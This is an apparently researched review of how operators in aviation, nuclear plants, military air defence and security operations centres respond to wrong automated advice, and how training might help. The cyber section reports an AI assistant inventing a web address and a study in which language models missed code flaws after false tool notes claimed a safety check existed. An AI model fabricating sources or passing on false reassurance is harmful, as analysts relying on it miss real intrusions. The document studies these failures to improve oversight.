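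By this definition, a pilot can therefore fly manually while computers control the engines and work out where the aircraft should go. The airline pilots in the earlier simulator study could control the aircraft by hand, but had more trouble with navigation and faulty instruments. An airline that only counted hours of manual flying could miss the skills that had faded most. It would learn more by regularly testing pilots on handling, navigation and instrument faults, and comparing the results before and after it changed its policy.

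Operators in other industries could make the same mistake. If a plant switches off automatic control but leaves the diagnosis on the screen, its operators practise adjusting valves but not finding faults. If it switches off only the diagnosis, the reverse is true. Neither exercise gives them practice in doubting a diagnosis that looks right.

Training at several levels of automation may also help operators understand automation's role. The NRC's review describes a 2003 experiment by Ryser in which trainee operators ran a simulated chemical plant. Those who worked at several levels came to understand that role better than those who trained mainly by hand or mainly with high automation.

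### The cost of switching the aid off

People usually do worse without an aid, since organisations buy aids that improve performance. In the third session of Volz's experiment, the alternating group, back on the slide rule after four weeks, answered 45% of questions correctly and took 12.3 minutes. The tablet group answered 97% correctly in 5.1 minutes. If a planning office with these results did one plan in ten by hand, the average time would rise only from 5.1 to 5.8 minutes, but the share of correct answers would fall from 97% to about 92%. These were beginners, so the loss should be smaller for skilled staff, but it will seldom be zero.

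An organisation can avoid most of the extra errors by running the aid in the background. The operator works out an answer alone, then sees the aid's answer before acting, and investigates if the two differ. This also provides the feedback that Volz's students lacked. It still takes time, and people who know a second answer is coming may not try as hard. It doesn't work for continuous control, where the operator's actions take effect at once.

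The NRC's review cites evidence that changing the level of automation in the middle of a task can harm performance. For live practice, supervisors should therefore turn the aid off at a natural break in a quiet period, and agree beforehand when to turn it back on.

But practising in quiet periods doesn't prepare people well for the moments when they are most likely to need the skill. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, for example, the control system returns the plant to manual operation when it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor or a turbine trip. Operators may therefore have to take over when the work is hardest. They can practise this safely only in a simulator, which takes them away from their normal work and requires other staff to cover for them.

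### When nobody could do the whole job by hand

Some automated work is too fast or too extensive for people to take over. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, planned to run as many as 12 of them from one control room with at least six operators. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review, a crew of this size needs a high level of automation to keep its workload manageable. The review draws on a visit in 2016, before the design was complete.

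NuScale planned for operators to occasionally do some normally automated tasks by hand to prevent skill loss. It did not expect them to run everything manually in a crisis. If a crew had a serious problem, the general guidance was to put the plant in a safe condition, usually by shutting it down. The design allowed for more than 30 days of cooling without outside power or pumps, so a shutdown would give the crew time to think.

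A fallback task is a smaller job that people can do without the automation to prevent the worst outcomes. It may mean stopping, slowing down or handling only the most urgent cases. Suppose a team can make 120 decisions an hour with an aid but only 20 by hand. If 15 of the 120 are urgent, the team can handle those and postpone the rest. If 30 are urgent, the fallback will fail however well people have practised, and the organisation needs more staff or a way to reduce incoming cases.

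A drill for this team should start with the full 120 cases and no ranking from the aid, because choosing the urgent ones is part of the task. The team also has to practise deciding when to stop using the aid. People may delay because stopping is expensive and the fault might clear by itself, so the organisation should set the conditions for stopping in advance.

Practising a fallback has a narrower benefit than practising the whole job. Operators who rehearse a shutdown may become very good at it, but they get little practice at diagnosing ordinary faults, so they may be no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. A fallback also needs a safe state to reach, such as a reactor shutdown. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its crew has to retain enough skill to land it.

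### How often is enough?

No experiment here establishes how often experienced operators need to practise. A rough starting point is the estimate in the last section that people lose half their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months without practice. If they lose the same proportion every month, and each practice session fully restores the skill, the longest acceptable gap is

t = h × log₂(1/r)

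where h is the time it takes to lose half the gain and r is the share the organisation wants to keep. With h at 6.5 months, keeping 90% of the gain takes practice about once a month, and keeping 80% takes practice about every two months.

Both assumptions are doubtful, and the estimate is an average over many tasks that involve movement. Beginners can lose skill much faster. The formula predicts a loss of about 5% in two weeks, but the share of correct answers in Volz's manual group fell by more than a quarter in that time. According to Ruhr University Bochum's (2022) announcement of a review of this research, people with more experience, motivation and general cognitive ability tend to retain complex skills for longer, and even minor refreshers have an effect.

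Volz's alternating group used the slide rule every four weeks and scored about the same at the end as those who used it every two weeks. This is weak evidence that practicing half as often works as well, because the alternating group had just 12 people and the true difference could be around 20 percentage points in either direction.

An organisation can choose a better practice interval by testing its own staff. It could randomly assign operators to a surprise test without the aid after one, three or six months, then schedule practice before too many fall below the required standard. The interval will probably differ between tasks, with diagnosis needing more frequent practice than manual control.

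A schedule that maintains skill may not improve monitoring. In the 1996 experiment, monitoring improved only within the same 90 minutes, so a monthly exercise might have no effect on how closely people watch the automation between exercises. To copy the experiment, operators would need ten minutes of manual work in every 90. That may be acceptable for watching a few gauges, but not for work in which every manual minute causes delays or extra errors.

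## What does the evidence say about military teams?

Military teams have worked with automated advice for decades. Two of their best-known accidents with it include one in which the system was wrong and one in which it had correct information. In 2003, US Army Patriot missile units shot down friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner although the ship's combat system had correct information about it.

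### Two air-defence systems and two kinds of error

Patriot and Aegis, the Navy system aboard the Vincennes, both track aircraft and missiles, help identify them, and can fire with or without a person's approval. Kahn and colleagues compared them in 2024 because the Army and the Navy had taught people to use similar technology in very different ways.

In 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, so the system would fire unless an operator stopped it. This suits ballistic missiles, which leave operators very little time to decide. Patriot successfully engaged them in this mode in both Gulf wars, according to *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). But in 2003 the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died in two of these incidents. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents,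 Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode that required an operator's approval to fire, but the operator made a commission error by approving an attack on a wrongly identified track.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance. It blamed a series of human and technical failures, including unsuitable displays, software and operating rules. Critics also blamed training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. An operator who rehearses the same response to the same display does not practise checking whether the display is right.

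Kahn and colleagues suggest that Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged its operators to trust it without question. But its reputation came from engaging ballistic missiles, which is little evidence of how well it identifies aircraft.

The Patriot accidents do not prove that exposing operators to system failures in training would have helped. Doctrine, displays, software and training all encouraged operators to trust the system, and nobody compared these crews with others who had practised on misidentified aircraft. Hawley and colleagues wrote that how to prepare people to supervise such systems was still not well understood.

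The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors took part in identifying each radar track, and they could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A Navy training document from 1991 warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning, yet crews still had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply did not come. Trainers who teach people to doubt an aid also need to teach them how to act when they doubt it.

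The document came too late to influence the crew of the Vincennes, who were under extreme stress. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, although the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a climbing civilian one. The ship shot the aircraft down, killing nearly 300 people.

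Kahn and her co-authors wrote in 2024 that the crew did not seem to recognise the correct information, but in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the crew rejected it. If the crew saw the information and rejected it, this was algorithm aversion. If they misread it under stress, more trust in Aegis might not have helped, because they would have trusted their misreading. In that case, they would have needed practice at reading the display and confirming each other's reports under pressure.

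The two cases cannot show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach was safer. They became famous because they went wrong, and there is no comparable count of the times crews correctly followed or overruled their systems.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested how future officers respond to advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judged whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had to compare each aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice trials with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

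After most answers, the cadets received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether its source had been tested extensively or was still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. These people were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

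Kahn and colleagues give two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers. Cadets switched 14% of the time and the public 23% in one set, compared with 6.5% and 11.6% in the other. The paper does not reconcile the two sets, but in both, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public.

Switching is a mistake only when it makes the answer worse. In the five easier trials, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The totals used to calculate these percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates estimated by a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for some differences between the groups.

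The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the source was. They switched in 8.5% of trials when it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it had not. For the public, the figures were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' response to evidence about reliability is a useful sign of judgement.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. Most of the cadets' "rejections" were probably cases in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it, so these rates probably do not measure algorithm aversion. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions used AI advice, so about 524 trials should have had it. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly every easier trial with AI advice, including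 those where the cadet already agreed with the AI. If half of the recommendations in these trials were correct, the 229 trials counted as "aversion" would be nearly nine in ten of the trials with correct advice.

The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is more credible, but the experiment can't show that military training caused it, because people weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets were American and mostly men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was mostly women. The cadets also knew more about AI, partly because they took part three years later, after chatbots had become common. Finally, the cadets were volunteers, the 45% of those invited who agreed to take part for a small amount of course credit.

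The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice trials, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, even if some of it is wrong. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice trials are a crude measure of skill. The model doesn't adjust for nationality or the year of the test.

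A fairer test would randomly split cadets into two groups, give only one group a course on AI advice, and then test both. It should also include missed alarms. Kahn and colleagues' experiment measured commission errors but not omission errors, because people could revise an answer only when they received advice.

### Soldiers who trusted people more than software

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross describe two experiments with Israeli military personnel that seem to show the opposite. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of an AI targeting aid, tested it with 2,015 people and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

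*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an automated aid. More detailed information removed this difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

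These results are strong evidence that soldiers will not automatically defer to a machine, because the sample was large, the participants had military experience, and the interface resembled a real one. But preferring human advice counts as algorithm aversion, as defined here, only if the rejected machine advice would have improved the decision, and approval rates alone cannot show that. A person who hesitates to approve a strike that could kill many civilians may be using good judgement.

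A lack of automation bias also means only that soldiers don't favour the aid's recommendations over a human officer's. They might still approve too many of both, for example 60% of the aid's and 70% of the officer's. Similarly, when more detail makes people as willing to follow the aid as a human officer, it may have helped them recognise good advice or made all of the aid's advice more persuasive.

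A study published by the Australian Army Research Centre put participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and observed what they did, rather than only asking what they would do. The AI's input made no detectable difference to their decisions, seemingly because they were confident enough in what they could see for themselves.

### When do people follow military advice?

These results can all be true because the people had different jobs and different evidence. The Australian participants could rely on what they saw themselves. An air-defence operator gets most of their information from the system, so if they reject its identification, they may have little other evidence to use.

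People also differed in how much experience they had with the aid. The Patriot operators knew their system's record of success. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the Israeli study as an experimental survey, and a survey gives people little time to build trust through repeated correct advice. The same soldiers might be suspicious of a new aid in their first week and stop checking it after six uneventful months, but neither the Israeli nor the West Point experiment followed people long enough to find out.

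Mistakes also have different costs. Let W be the harm from attacking the wrong target and M the harm from failing to attack a real enemy. If these are the only two costs, it makes sense to attack when the chance that the target is an enemy is greater than

W / (W + M)

If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally bad, an officer should fire when more than 50% sure that the target is hostile. For a ship that may be under attack, failing to fire might be ten times worse, which lowers the threshold to 9%. For a planned strike near a crowded building, a wrong attack might be ten times worse, which raises it to 91%. An officer who is 60% sure should fire in the first case and wait in the second. This could explain why soldiers follow advice to fire in air defence but hesitate over planned strikes, even if they trust the machines equally in both. The calculation leaves out the law, which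 may forbid an attack regardless of which mistake would be worse.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared two kinds of aid in an experiment in which 18 people made decisions about engaging targets. Some aids only organised the relevant information, and others also helped with the decision. Reliable aids of both kinds made people faster. When a generally reliable aid was wrong, people's accuracy suffered more if it had helped with the decision than if it had only organised the information. With less reliable aids, errors from both kinds did harm. The experiment did not test ways of training people, but it suggests that practice with wrong recommendations is most important for aids that recommend what to do.

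In practice, organising information can be hard to separate from recommending an action. The think tank IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* gives the example of an aid that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. An analyst still chooses from the list, but the ranking has already influenced the choice. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. The same caution applies to findings about training, because an exercise that teaches people to question a recommended strike may not teach them to ask which targets are missing from the list.

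### What armed forces require and practise

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train people who use military AI or approve its use. The training should help them understand what a system can and cannot do, make informed judgements about when to use it, and reduce the risk of automation bias. A draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 also called for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias. The provisions that Kahn and colleagues quote from these texts do not call for practice with wrong advice, so a country could follow either text by giving a lecture.

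Kahn and colleagues cite a 2023 Defense Department directive as part of US policy on human oversight of the use of force. This oversight gives a person a chance to catch an error, but the Patriot accidents show that the person also needs the skill, time and information to do so.

This matters more as armed forces use AI on a larger scale. An article from Georgia Tech (2026) cites a Washington Post report that AI helped the US military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran. Kahn and colleagues describe an earlier case in which 20 people in a US Army corps, using an AI targeting system called Maven, performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If Maven failed, 20 people could not do the work of 2,000, however well they had practised, so they would need a fallback task, such as handling only the most urgent targets.

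In an article for the Modern War Institute, the US Army psychologist Michael Hay points out that units already train with maps and compasses for times when satellite navigation is degraded. He argues that they should also prepare for AI advice that is denied, manipulated or wrong.

Practice with the receiver off prepares soldiers for a lost signal but not for a false one. If an adversary sends a false signal, the receiver still shows a position, and soldiers have to notice that the hills around them do not match it.

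A map is a good check on satellite navigation because a false signal cannot change it. Analysts using an AI targeting aid may have no such check, particularly if the aid also selects the images and messages they use to judge its advice.

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, proposes appointing officers in military units to promote knowledge of AI and record its flaws and users' mistakes. Trainers could then use these records to include realistic errors in exercises.

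| Practice | Does it exist? | Evidence that it helps people catch wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching cadets about AI at West Point | Yes | A comparison with the public that was not randomised |
| Using maps when satellite navigation is degraded | Yes | None for AI advice |
| Exercises with denied, manipulated or wrong AI advice | Proposed | No published trial |
| Officers who record AI flaws and users' mistakes | Proposed | No published trial |

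Some armed forces may already run exercises with faulty AI advice and keep the results secret. But an exercise can show that training works only if someone compares the participants with similar people who did not take part. It isn't enough that participants find the exercise realistic or learn about a weakness.

In one of the US Air Force's experiments on how people and AI work together, the best of several AI tools planned operations faster and with fewer errors than military professionals, according to Breaking Defense (2026). This is a reason to use the tools, but it also makes indiscriminate doubt riskier, because officers who reject the AI's plan may replace it with a worse one.

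### How war differs from the laboratory

The cabin experiments provide the best evidence on failure exposure, but their participants were students who worked alone and faced no danger. Military teams may have less time and sleep, and rank can make it harder for members to object. They may also never learn whether the advice was right.

When time is short, even careful checking can do more harm than good. Suppose an air-defence system identifies 1,000 objects as enemy missiles, but ten are friendly aircraft. Checking would save eight of the aircraft. If the delay lets through 1% of the 990 real missiles, or about ten, and each does as much harm as shooting down an aircraft, checking does slightly more harm than it prevents. If the delay lets through only 0.2%, or about two, checking is clearly worthwhile.

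Where there is no time to check, people have to decide beforehand when the system may fire automatically. Training can help them plan for this and recognise when conditions have changed, for example when the missile threat has passed and friendly aircraft are returning. Planned strikes may leave hours or days to compare sources, so checking habits learned in the laboratory are more likely to carry over.

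But even planned work can become rushed. Shereshevsky gives the example of an AI that produces 50 targets a day, compared with 100 a year from a traditional process. If a team takes two hours to check each target, checking would grow from 200 hours a year to 100 hours a day. Even with trained operators, commanders would have to add staff, accept fewer targets or allow shorter checks.

Rank affects what happens after somebody notices an error. In the cabin simulation, a student who doubted a diagnosis could reject it, but a junior analyst who doubts automated advice may have to contradict a senior officer who has already accepted it. Hay worries that commanders may also use AI to protect themselves, because an officer who follows its advice can claim to have used the best tool available, while one who overrules it and is wrong may look reckless. If so, exposing people to automation failures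 could teach them to recognise bad advice without making them willing to act on their doubts.

Senior officers also decide how much risk their subordinates must accept. Early press reports suggested that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to judge each target from an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think that claim was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, training operators to be more careful would do little unless commanders also changed the rules.

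Teams may also talk less when they have automated advice. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used a paper checklist or an electronic one that suggested decisions. When the suggestions were wrong, crews with the electronic checklist followed them more often, and they talked less before deciding. A military exercise should therefore train the whole team together. In some exercises, the trainer could let a junior member be the first to see evidence that contradicts the advice, then record whether that person speaks up and whether the commander listens.

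Evidence on whether fatigue makes people check automated advice less is mixed. In an experiment with a simulated process-control task, people who had been awake for more than 20 hours were more careful with an automated aid than when they were rested. However, they did worse on a secondary task and were at greater risk of doing badly when the aid failed and they had to work by hand. A single night without sleep in a laboratory is also very different from weeks of danger and broken sleep. Hay recommends studying how fatigue and stress affect soldiers' use of AI at the Army's combat training centres, where it runs its most realistic exercises.

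Military teams may find it harder to get the quick feedback that the cabin simulation provided. After an airstrike, they may never find out whether the person killed was a fighter. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time but only one error in five is discovered, it will appear to be wrong 1% of the time. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile when more than 2.5% of recommendations were wrong, so an operator who judged the aid by its known errors would stop checking when it was still worth doing.

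Exercises can provide feedback that war does not, because the trainers know whether the advice was correct. But the benefit may not last if soldiers then spend months receiving advice that seems right. Investigating a random sample of past recommendations, including ones nobody complained about, would give soldiers a better estimate of the aid's errors. In many cases, though, investigators may be unable to reach the site or establish what happened.

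An adversary can also choose when the aid fails. Suppose a team catches 90% of the aid's errors in quiet periods, which make up 90% of its time, and 40% when it is busy. The team will catch 85% of errors that occur at random, but only 40% if an adversary waits for the busy periods to cause them. A team with a good average score could therefore still have a serious weakness, so trainers should test teams when they are busiest, such as during a simulated raid or a change of shift.

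The training may even help the adversary. If soldiers learn to abandon an aid whenever they suspect manipulation, an attacker can deprive them of it by planting one obvious error. Exercises should therefore include attacks that affect only part of the aid's information, so that teams practise finding out what they can still trust. Exercises should also include false warnings of an attack, to test whether teams stop using good advice.

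To test whether this training works, the Army's training centres could randomly assign some units to practise with wrong and manipulated advice, and others to spend the same time on ordinary exercises with the same aid. Several weeks later, both groups would face new errors among mostly correct recommendations, in quiet and busy periods. Researchers would have to compare whole units because members of a unit influence one another, so 200 soldiers in ten units would provide much less evidence than 200 soldiers working alone.

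## What does the evidence say about cyber defence teams?

Cyber defence teams, like air-defence crews, know little about an attack beyond what their systems show them. Many large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), where analysts watch for intrusions into computers and networks. Detection software raises alerts, and the analysts sort them, investigate the suspicious ones and respond, for example by locking an account. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day, and that many organisations never investigate nearly half of the alerts they receive.

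Much of a cyber defence analyst's work is looking things up. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a university security operations centre where two of the researchers worked as analysts during a 14-month study. An analyst would check the reputation of an outside address, then find out which computer had contacted it and whose computer it was, copying each result into the next system. The researchers built an AI assistant that does these searches and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. The analyst can edit or reject the draft and remains responsible for the decision.

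Other assistants make more decisions without an analyst. Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a Microsoft product that closes reported emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts never review them. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs. One was the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees. The company uses a language model to handle some alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

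An assistant can fail at any of these points:

| Task | Wrong advice | Spoofed advice | Missing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking alerts | A real intrusion goes to the bottom of the queue | An attacker has made the intrusion look routine | Analysts have to set priorities themselves |
| Summarising evidence | The summary omits or invents a detail | The summary repeats false information from a source the attacker controls | Analysts have to search each system |
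| Closing alerts | The assistant closes a real intrusion | False evidence makes the intrusion look harmless | Thousands of harmless alerts stay in the queue |
| Responding | An innocent user loses access | False evidence directs the response at the wrong computer | Nothing happens until a person acts |

A wrongly closed alert is especially hard to catch because, like a missed alarm in the cabin, it gives the analyst nothing to question.

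### One intrusion among 9,001 closed alerts

Suppose that 10,000 alerts arrive and ten of them come from intrusions. An assistant closes 9,000 harmless alerts but also wrongly closes one of the ten from intrusions. Analysts now have 999 alerts to investigate, including nine from intrusions. The tenth is among the 9,001 closed alerts.

This may still be an improvement. A team that could investigate only a random half of the original alerts would miss about five of the ten intrusions. The assistant also makes intrusions about nine times as common in the analysts' queue, which should make them easier to notice.

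A random sample of 100 closed alerts has only a 1.1% chance of including the intrusion. A reviewer who kept checking until the intrusion turned up would look at about 4,500 alerts on average, which would take 750 hours at ten minutes each. It would be hard to stay vigilant for even a small part of that time.

A sample with no errors also gives little reassurance. If 3% of the closures were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about one time in 20, yet 3% of 9,001 is 270, far more than the ten intrusions that occurred. The assistant's overall accuracy is no better as a guide. With one intrusion among them, 99.99% of the closures are correct, and the figure would still be 99.9% if the assistant had closed all ten.

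A better way to measure missed intrusions is to stage known attacks and count how many the assistant closes. If it closes five out of 50, the best estimate of its miss rate is 10%, though the true rate could be from about 3% to 22%. Supervisors can also add staged attacks to the closures that analysts review, so that analysts see attacks there more often.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested whether email attacks succeed more often when they are rare. Participants each handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each person at that rate met only about three attacks, too few to measure any individual's performance well, but the overall pattern matches the prevalence effect in baggage screening.

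Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which automation that stops most attacks leaves people worse at catching the rest. This applies to a spam filter, which removes attacks before anyone sees them. An assistant that removes harmless alerts makes attacks more common among those that remain, so its effect on vigilance depends on whether the analyst is reviewing the remaining alerts or the removed ones.

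Assistance may also reduce fatigue. In one study described in Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t*, analysts who used AI kept a steadier pace, and their notes lost less detail between the first task and the second. Two tasks are too few to show what happens over months of mostly correct advice.

### When the assistant clears an attack

The most direct evidence on how analysts respond to wrong advice comes from Microsoft's trial of its own assistant. Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company, and each classified 25 emails as malicious or harmless. One group worked without the assistant. Another saw its verdicts and explanations, and knew that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

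The assistant made no mistakes on the emails in the trial, so Bono created some by changing its verdicts and explanations. Each queue contained one attack wrongly marked as safe and one harmless email wrongly flagged. Analysts could check each verdict against the email's text, links and attachments. The table shows how often they made the wrong decision.

| Email | With the assistant | Without it |
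|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% |
| Attack, wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |

The differences in the first and last rows could easily be due to chance. Wrongly clearing an attack clearly did harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain (the rough 95% confidence interval is 12 to 46 percentage points). Part of the effect may also come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the assistant saw all the flagged emails first, so the wrongly cleared attack always came later, while the comparison group saw the emails in random order. A third group saw the emails in the same order as the assistant group but without the verdicts, but the published comparison of these errors leaves that group out.

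Overall, analysts missed about 0.9 attacks per queue with or without the assistant. With it, they missed fewer of the attacks it flagged but more of those it cleared, and they flagged about four fewer harmless emails.

The assistant seems to have changed the analysts' threshold for calling an email malicious more than their ability to tell malicious emails from safe ones. On the emails it cleared, their sensitivity was about 1.2, compared with 1.3 for analysts who judged similar emails without it. But their criterion rose from −0.3 to 0.5, so they needed much stronger evidence to call an email malicious.

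This was partly reasonable, because 19 of the 20 cleared emails were harmless. The trial awarded four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a harmless email. An analyst who accepted all 20 clearances would have scored 19 points on them, slightly more than the average of about 18.5. Bono concludes that analysts gain little by reviewing cleared emails and supports closing them automatically.

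That conclusion depends on how harmful a missed attack is. The analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the assistant had wrongly cleared, and automatic closing would have caught none. If identifying an attack had been worth more than about five points, reviewing the cleared emails would have scored higher than accepting every clearance, not counting the analysts' time. A company might consider one successful attack hundreds of times worse than a false alarm.

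The result for wrongly flagged emails is harder to interpret because the trial included only five of them, and about half of the analysts misjudged them even without the assistant. Bono takes the result as evidence that analysts do not simply approve the assistant's "malicious" verdicts, but the emails may have been difficult.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested 34 non-experts on phishing emails and 24 on network intrusions. With help from a language model, people changed a wrong answer to a right one in 28 cases and a right answer to a wrong one in eight. They ignored correct advice in 14 cases. In the phishing task, they were more likely to follow advice that sounded confident. Each person judged only two or three cases with the model, so the experiment cannot show how reliance develops. Some people did better when they later worked alone. Tariq and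 colleagues suggest that using the model helped them learn, but practice could also explain the improvement.

A dissertation on military cyber-intelligence compared three techniques for questioning AI advice with a control condition, using 156 participants. The most effective, adversarial questioning, raised decision accuracy by 13 percentage points, or 1.3 standard deviations. An effect that large needs independent confirmation, especially as the dissertation is in an open repository that does not require peer review. Because the study tested ways of questioning advice, it is not evidence that practising with wrong advice works.

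### When the assistant believes a false clearance

An assistant may pass on an error made by another tool. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis program. Some notes falsely claimed that the code contained a necessary safety check, and others falsely claimed that a check was missing. When notes falsely claimed that a check was present, the share of real flaws that some models found was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. False claims that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, partly because the models looked for the check and found it.

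The models, like Bono's analysts, were therefore most easily misled by false reassurance. If a tool marks an attack as harmless and the assistant repeats that conclusion, an analyst may think two sources agree when there is only one. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Having a model check each claim against the code in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could be due to chance.

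Trainers could apply the same idea to people by having them check a tool's clearance against the original evidence before reading the assistant's summary. None of these experiments tested this with analysts.

### Nobody may know the right answer

Even experienced people in a SOC may disagree about what an alert means, whereas a wrong repair in the cabin simulation becomes apparent within a minute. Banstola and colleagues compared the assistant's drafts with the final reports on 108 alerts. Analysts used at least part of the draft in 91% of cases, but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. In seven cases, the assistant labelled an alert malicious and the analyst labelled it harmless. The researchers considered one of these a clear mistake by the assistant and the other six matters of judgement.

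Analysts often had local knowledge that the assistant lacked. For example, the assistant was uncertain about 15 alerts for a type of connection that looks suspicious but is common among students who run their own devices. The analysts closed these alerts as harmless. One analyst asked where a web address had come from and found that the assistant had invented it.

These examples show that the analysts did not accept all of the assistant's verdicts. But they made a verdict less serious in 34 cases and more serious in only two. Since most alerts are harmless, the analysts were probably right most of the time. However, nobody independently checked the closed alerts, so if the assistant and the analyst had both missed an intrusion, the records would have shown agreement.

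Analysts may also check less as they get used to an assistant. A manager told Thurner and colleagues that people skip one review because the tool has worked well, then skip more until the tool is making the decisions. The practitioners considered over-reliance the most serious of five risks, and a few admitted that they did not always check. These are opinions and recollections, but they describe the same feedback loop between trust and checking that Manzey and colleagues proposed. One frequent user in the university SOC said near the end of the study, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

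### Changing tools, changing staff and fast responses

The university's assistant changed during the study, whereas the cabin operators' aid stayed the same from one fault to the next. The researchers added screenshots of the assistant's sources and a new report layout, and analysts wrote their own instructions for it, which they used on 55 of the 108 alerts. Two analysts on the same shift could therefore have assistants that behaved differently. Training that teaches people to recognise a particular error may soon be out of date.

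The screenshots made the assistant's work easier to check, and analysts became much more willing to use it. A screenshot proves that the model did not invent a result, but the source could still be wrong.

The student analysts stayed for one to two years and worked 10 to 20 hours a week, so a team trained one year could be largely new the next. Analysts also hand unfinished cases to the next shift, who may not know which parts of a draft have been verified. Teams therefore need to practise handing over the evidence they have checked as well as the conclusion.

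Some responses happen too fast for anyone to check. Thurner and colleagues interviewed one analyst who thought automated responses were too risky and another who argued delay was worse, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. SecureWorld's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* recommends automating a response according to how easily people can undo it.

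Closing an alert can be unsafe even though an analyst can reopen it. If the alert was real, nobody will reopen it until something else reveals the intrusion, and by then the attacker may have stolen the data. When automated responses happen too fast to review first, analysts need practice in noticing a harmful action afterwards, reversing it and deciding when to switch the automation off.

Many of the practitioners wanted assistants to err on the side of false alarms. Suppose a more cautious setting in the earlier example leaves all ten intrusions in the queue but closes only 7,010 harmless alerts. Analysts would have 2,990 alerts to investigate instead of 999. At ten minutes each, they would spend about 330 more hours to find one more intrusion. This could be worthwhile only if the team has those hours and keeps taking the alerts seriously.

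### Staging failures in a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated network where teams practise against staged attacks. As in a military exercise, the organisers know what happened, so they can tell analysts which alerts they wrongly closed and which correct advice they rejected.

Organisers could have the assistant mark an attack as harmless, base its advice on a falsified log, stop working during a busy shift, or crash while its screen still looks normal. They could do all of this without planting errors in the live system.

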